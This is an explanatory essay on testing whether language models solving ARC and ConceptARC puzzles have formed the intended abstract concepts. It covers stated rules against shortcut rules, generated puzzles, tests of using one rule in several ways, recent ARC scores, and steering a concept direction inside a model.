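Correct answers are not enough to show that a model has formed the intended concept, because different rules can give the same answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle in which the input is a row of colours and the output is the colour in the middle. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 received the colours as digits and gave the right answer, but its rule was to take the digits that occur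 least often, sort them, and pick the second smallest. This rule gives 5 for the row 3, 5, 8, where 5 is in the middle, but it also gives 5 for the row 5, 3, 8, where the middle digit is 3.

### A puzzle about inside and outside

The puzzle comes from ConceptARC, which Melanie Mitchell and two colleagues published in 2023. It is a simpler relative of François Chollet's puzzle set, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "above and below" or "same and different", and each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 tests. The puzzles for one concept look different from each other, so a solver that handles them all probably has something more general than a trick that works for only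 one layout.

In one of the puzzles for "inside and outside", some magenta cells lie inside another shape and some lie outside it. In the output, the cells outside have turned black and those inside haven't changed. Most people would describe the rule as "remove the magenta things that are outside the shape".

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a different rule: a magenta cell turns black if it touches a black cell in a black area that reaches the edge of the grid. This rule fits all the examples and is a reasonable way to compute what is outside. But if a new grid had a solid three-by-three magenta square outside the shape, the rule would remove only eight of the square's cells, because the central cell touches only magenta cells. A test grid without such a square can't distinguish the two rules.

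### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Beger and colleagues therefore asked three models, which could run Python code, for both the output grid and the rule in words. People had given both in the original ConceptARC study, where they saw pictures and drew their answers. The researchers sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits the examples in some other way, and a wrong rule doesn't fit them. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns cover only the right answers.

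| Solver and input | Right answers | Intended rule, all tests | Intended | Unintended | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 57.3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 46.0 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 57.5 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 40.0 | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8 | 23.5 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9 | 14.4 | 57.6 | 6.1 | 33.3 |
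| People, images | 73 | not recorded | 91.1 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

With text input, o3 gave slightly more right answers than people did, but it stated an unintended or wrong rule for over a quarter of them. With images, the models stated the intended rule much more often than they produced the right grid. Many of these failures were visual errors, such as misjudging the size of the grid. The number of right answers therefore overstates how often the models found the concept with text input and understates it with images.

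Accuracy can also rank models wrongly. When the tasks were given as text, o3 beat Claude by about 20 points, but the two models gave the intended rule equally often. About half the gap comes from right answers that o3 reached using other rules. The other half comes from tests in which Claude gave the intended rule but the wrong grid, sometimes only because the grid was in the wrong format.

A model's stated rule is useful evidence only if it is related to how the model found the answer. In over 90% of cases, the grid matched the rule, even when both were wrong. However, the rule describes a single attempt rather than a fixed property of the model. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the tests three times, only about 55% of the rules fell into the same class every time.

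They also tried a test that doesn't depend on the model's explanation. They replaced the arbitrary digits that stand for colours in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&", then gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2, a later model than o3. Its accuracy on the original ARC fell from 77–81% to 63–67%. This suggests that the model relied partly on the digits, although unusual symbols may also be harder to read.

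### People take shortcuts too

One could object that this holds models to a standard that people don't meet. The human participants saw pictures, which have no digits to sort, and nobody has tested whether they would use the same shortcuts if they were given text. People also misstate their rules. In 5% of the cases that the researchers could classify, a person drew the right grid but wrote a rule that didn't fit the examples.

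The 91% figure for people also leaves out the 19% of right answers whose rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If none of those answers came from the intended rule, the human share would be 74%, about the same as o3's 73%. This assumption is extreme, but it shows that the size of the gap is uncertain.

In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people, with up to three attempts at each. A supervised group solved 90% and a larger online group 80%, but individual scores in the online group ranged from 14% to 100%. People often made the same mistakes. In a puzzle about completing a rotating pattern, 54 people drew the correct grid on the first attempt, and more than 54 drew one of three common wrong grids.

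Those people had presumably found a rule other than the one the designers intended. Likewise, a model that finds an unintended rule may still be able to form abstractions. But it may treat new cases differently from how a person would, which matters if the aim is for it to learn a human concept. For that purpose, the most informative tests are cases where the intended rule and the likely shortcuts give different answers, such as the solid magenta square.

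### More cases of the same rule

Writing many such cases by hand is slow. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates puzzles from three parts: a layout, a way of selecting objects, and an action. For example, the layout may be a hollow yellow rectangle with red markers around and inside it, the selection "inside the rectangle", and the action "turn green". Replacing "inside" with "above" gives a puzzle about a different concept. They generated 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts, and checked them by hand. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids.

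They tested only models with public weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B (27 billion weights), solved 63% of the test grids. It scored 83% on finding the centre, 58% on "inside and outside" and 33% on counting. The language models averaged 31%, compared with 54% on the original ConceptARC. The new puzzles may be harder, or the models may have trained on the old ones, which have been public since 2023.

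Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. With the same average accuracy, it would have solved all ten for about 1% of the puzzles if its errors were independent, and for 63% if it always solved either all of a puzzle's grids or none. The true figure lies between these, so the model often had a rule that works for only some grids, or had the right rule but made mistakes applying it. A solver that has the right rule but gets 3% of its grids wrong would fail at least one of the ten in 26% of puzzles.

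### One rule in five uses

Someone who understands a rule can do more with it than apply it. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, took the 400 training puzzles of the original ARC and asked models to use each rule in five other ways:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge which of five pairs of grids follow it;
- make up a new pair that follows it;
- repair a faulty pair;
- find an input that would produce a given output.

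Programs checked all the answers, so nobody had to read rules. The researchers also wrote 50 new puzzles that no model could have trained on. The table compares the percentage of puzzles each model solved in the ordinary way with the percentage for which it passed all five tests.

| Model | ARC, ordinary | ARC, all five | New puzzles, ordinary | New puzzles, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84 | 47 | 31 | 6 |
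| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 58 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 38 | 64 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63 | 39 | 17 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73 | 21 | 24 | 1 |

Some of this drop is expected, because five tests give a model five chances to fail. To measure this effect, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles it had passed completely. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when the five tests used the rule in different ways, and in 20.2% when all five tested the same use. So most of the failures came from ordinary unreliability, and only a few from having to use the rule in a new way. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning. Claude passed all five tests on 38% of the ARC puzzles with a generous reasoning budget and on 22% without one.

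Beger, Yi and Mitchell conclude that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. For example, in 113 of the 639 cases where GPT-5.4 wrote a correct program, it then produced an invalid new pair of grids. But each request started a fresh conversation, so the model couldn't see its program and had to work out the rule again. The contradictions may therefore show only that it doesn't find the same rule every time.

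The two later studies used newer models than the 2025 study, many more test cases per puzzle, and automatic scoring. Automatic scoring makes large tests practical, but it can't distinguish an intended rule from an unintended one that gives the same outputs. Gemini's rule about black areas would be scored as correct until a test grid contained a solid square. Neither of the later studies sorted rules by the concept they used, so it isn't known whether newer models use the intended concepts more often than o3 did.

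### ARC scores in December 2026

The strongest current models far outperform those in all three studies and can solve nearly all of the ARC series. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results released on 4 December for ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the original. The winning system solved 91.25% of the hidden puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and even the goal by experiment. In the standard set-up, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. Astra scores 100% with software that preserves its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier version of Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That version wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in a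 shorthand it had made up. This looks much like forming concepts for an unfamiliar world, although the model does it in writing.

Because the software also affects scores, a low score may not mean that a model lacks a concept. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the model's weights, and whatever concepts they contain, stayed the same. High scores are also hard to trace to a cause. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes a system that scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3, and attributes this to many choices of design, training and software, none of them decisive. A researcher who changed one training loss could hardly detect its effect on the overall score of such a system.

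A successor, ARC-AGI-4, should appear in early 2027 and test whether models can create new ideas. Training models only on old text is another way to test this.

### Changing a direction inside the model

Tests of behaviour don't show where in the network a concept is represented, or whether it has a single representation. Mondorf and colleagues therefore recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activity after it had read each puzzle's three examples. They measured how often the activity for two puzzles with the same label was closer together than the activity for two with different labels, where chance is 50%. At the best layer, the figure was 73% when the label was the action, such as recolouring or removing, and 64% when it was the concept, such as "inside and outside".

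The model may still have the concept of being inside, because a single direction among thousands could encode it without much affecting the distances between puzzles. The clustering also doesn't show that the model uses the actions it encodes. Mondorf and colleagues point out that their evidence is only correlational, and suggest moving a puzzle's representation towards another cluster to see whether the model's answer changes to match.

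For "inside and outside", such an experiment could start with pairs of puzzles that differ only in whether the objects inside or outside a shape turn green. The concept's direction is the difference between the averages:

$$d = \bar h_{\text{outside}} - \bar h_{\text{inside}}$$

While the model works on an "inside" puzzle, the experimenter replaces its representation $h$ with $h + \lambda d$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. If $d$ encodes the concept, the model should now turn the objects outside the shape green and leave everything else alone. A random direction of the same length shouldn't have this effect. The most informative test would use the same $d$ on puzzles where the objects disappear instead of turning green. If it works there too, the direction doesn't depend on the action, as one would expect of an abstract representation.

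Experiments of this type worked for the hidden country in Gemma's puzzles and for singular and plural verbs, but not for French gender, so a negative result can be hard to interpret. Each kind of evidence can mislead in both directions:

| Evidence | How a model could pass without the concept | How a model could fail with it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on new cases | None of the cases separates the concept from a shortcut. | It misreads the picture or copies one cell wrongly. |
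| A stated rule | It has learned how people describe such puzzles, but finds the answer in another way. | It describes the rule badly, as people sometimes do. |
| Changing a direction | The direction encodes something that usually goes with the concept, such as being near the centre of the grid. | It encodes the concept along a curve, or has a second copy elsewhere. |

These errors have different causes, so agreement between the three is much stronger evidence than a high score on any one of them.

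### What a training researcher needs from a test

A test for comparing training methods has to use little compute, because each method needs several runs with different seeds. It has to work on small models, since few people can afford to train a large one for every idea, and success on a small model should predict success on a large one. The test also shouldn't rely on the labels used in training, because a method can then succeed by fitting those labels, much as Guide Labs' models scored well on a penalty that their training had lowered.

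| Test | Cheap? | Works on small models? | Independent of training labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptARC with sorted rules | No, people have to read every rule | No, the model must explain itself | Yes, if the puzzles weren't in the training data |
| Generated ConceptARC puzzles | Yes | Yes, for special-purpose networks | Yes, with newly generated puzzles |
| Five uses of one rule | Partly, since programs do the scoring | No, the model must write programs | Yes, for new puzzles |
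| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | Yes | Yes, for special-purpose networks | Yes, if the puzzles weren't in the training data |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No, at least $17,000 per run for GPT-6 Astra | No, the model must plan over many moves | Yes, for hidden games |
| Abstraction score | Yes | Yes | Only for concepts left out of training |
| Changing a direction | Yes, with access to the weights | Yes, if the model can do the task | Only for concepts left out of training |

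The special-purpose networks are very cheap to train. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* trained a small transformer from scratch to that score in an hour and a half. Mondorf and colleagues trained VARC, a network with 18 million weights, on the examples in their own puzzles. It solved 18% of the test grids with three examples per puzzle and 77% with 24, more than any language model they tested. But VARC learned these particular puzzles, whereas a language model has to work out a new rule from the prompt. Small language models mostly fail at this. Qwen3-8B solved only 4% of the test grids, so it would be hard to tell if a change in training made it worse. The abstraction score is more practical for models of this size.

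None of these tests has yet met the last condition. The scores for the 16 concepts in *ConceptARC at Scale* do allow a rough check of whether the same concepts are hard for small and large models. The correlation is 0.91 between the 9- and 27-billion-weight versions of Qwen3.5, but only 0.48 between VARC, a special-purpose network, and the larger Qwen model. A smaller model of the same family therefore seems a much better guide to which concepts are hard for a large model. To learn whether small models also show which training method is better for large ones, someone would have to train models of several sizes with each method and check whether the methods rank in the same order at each size.
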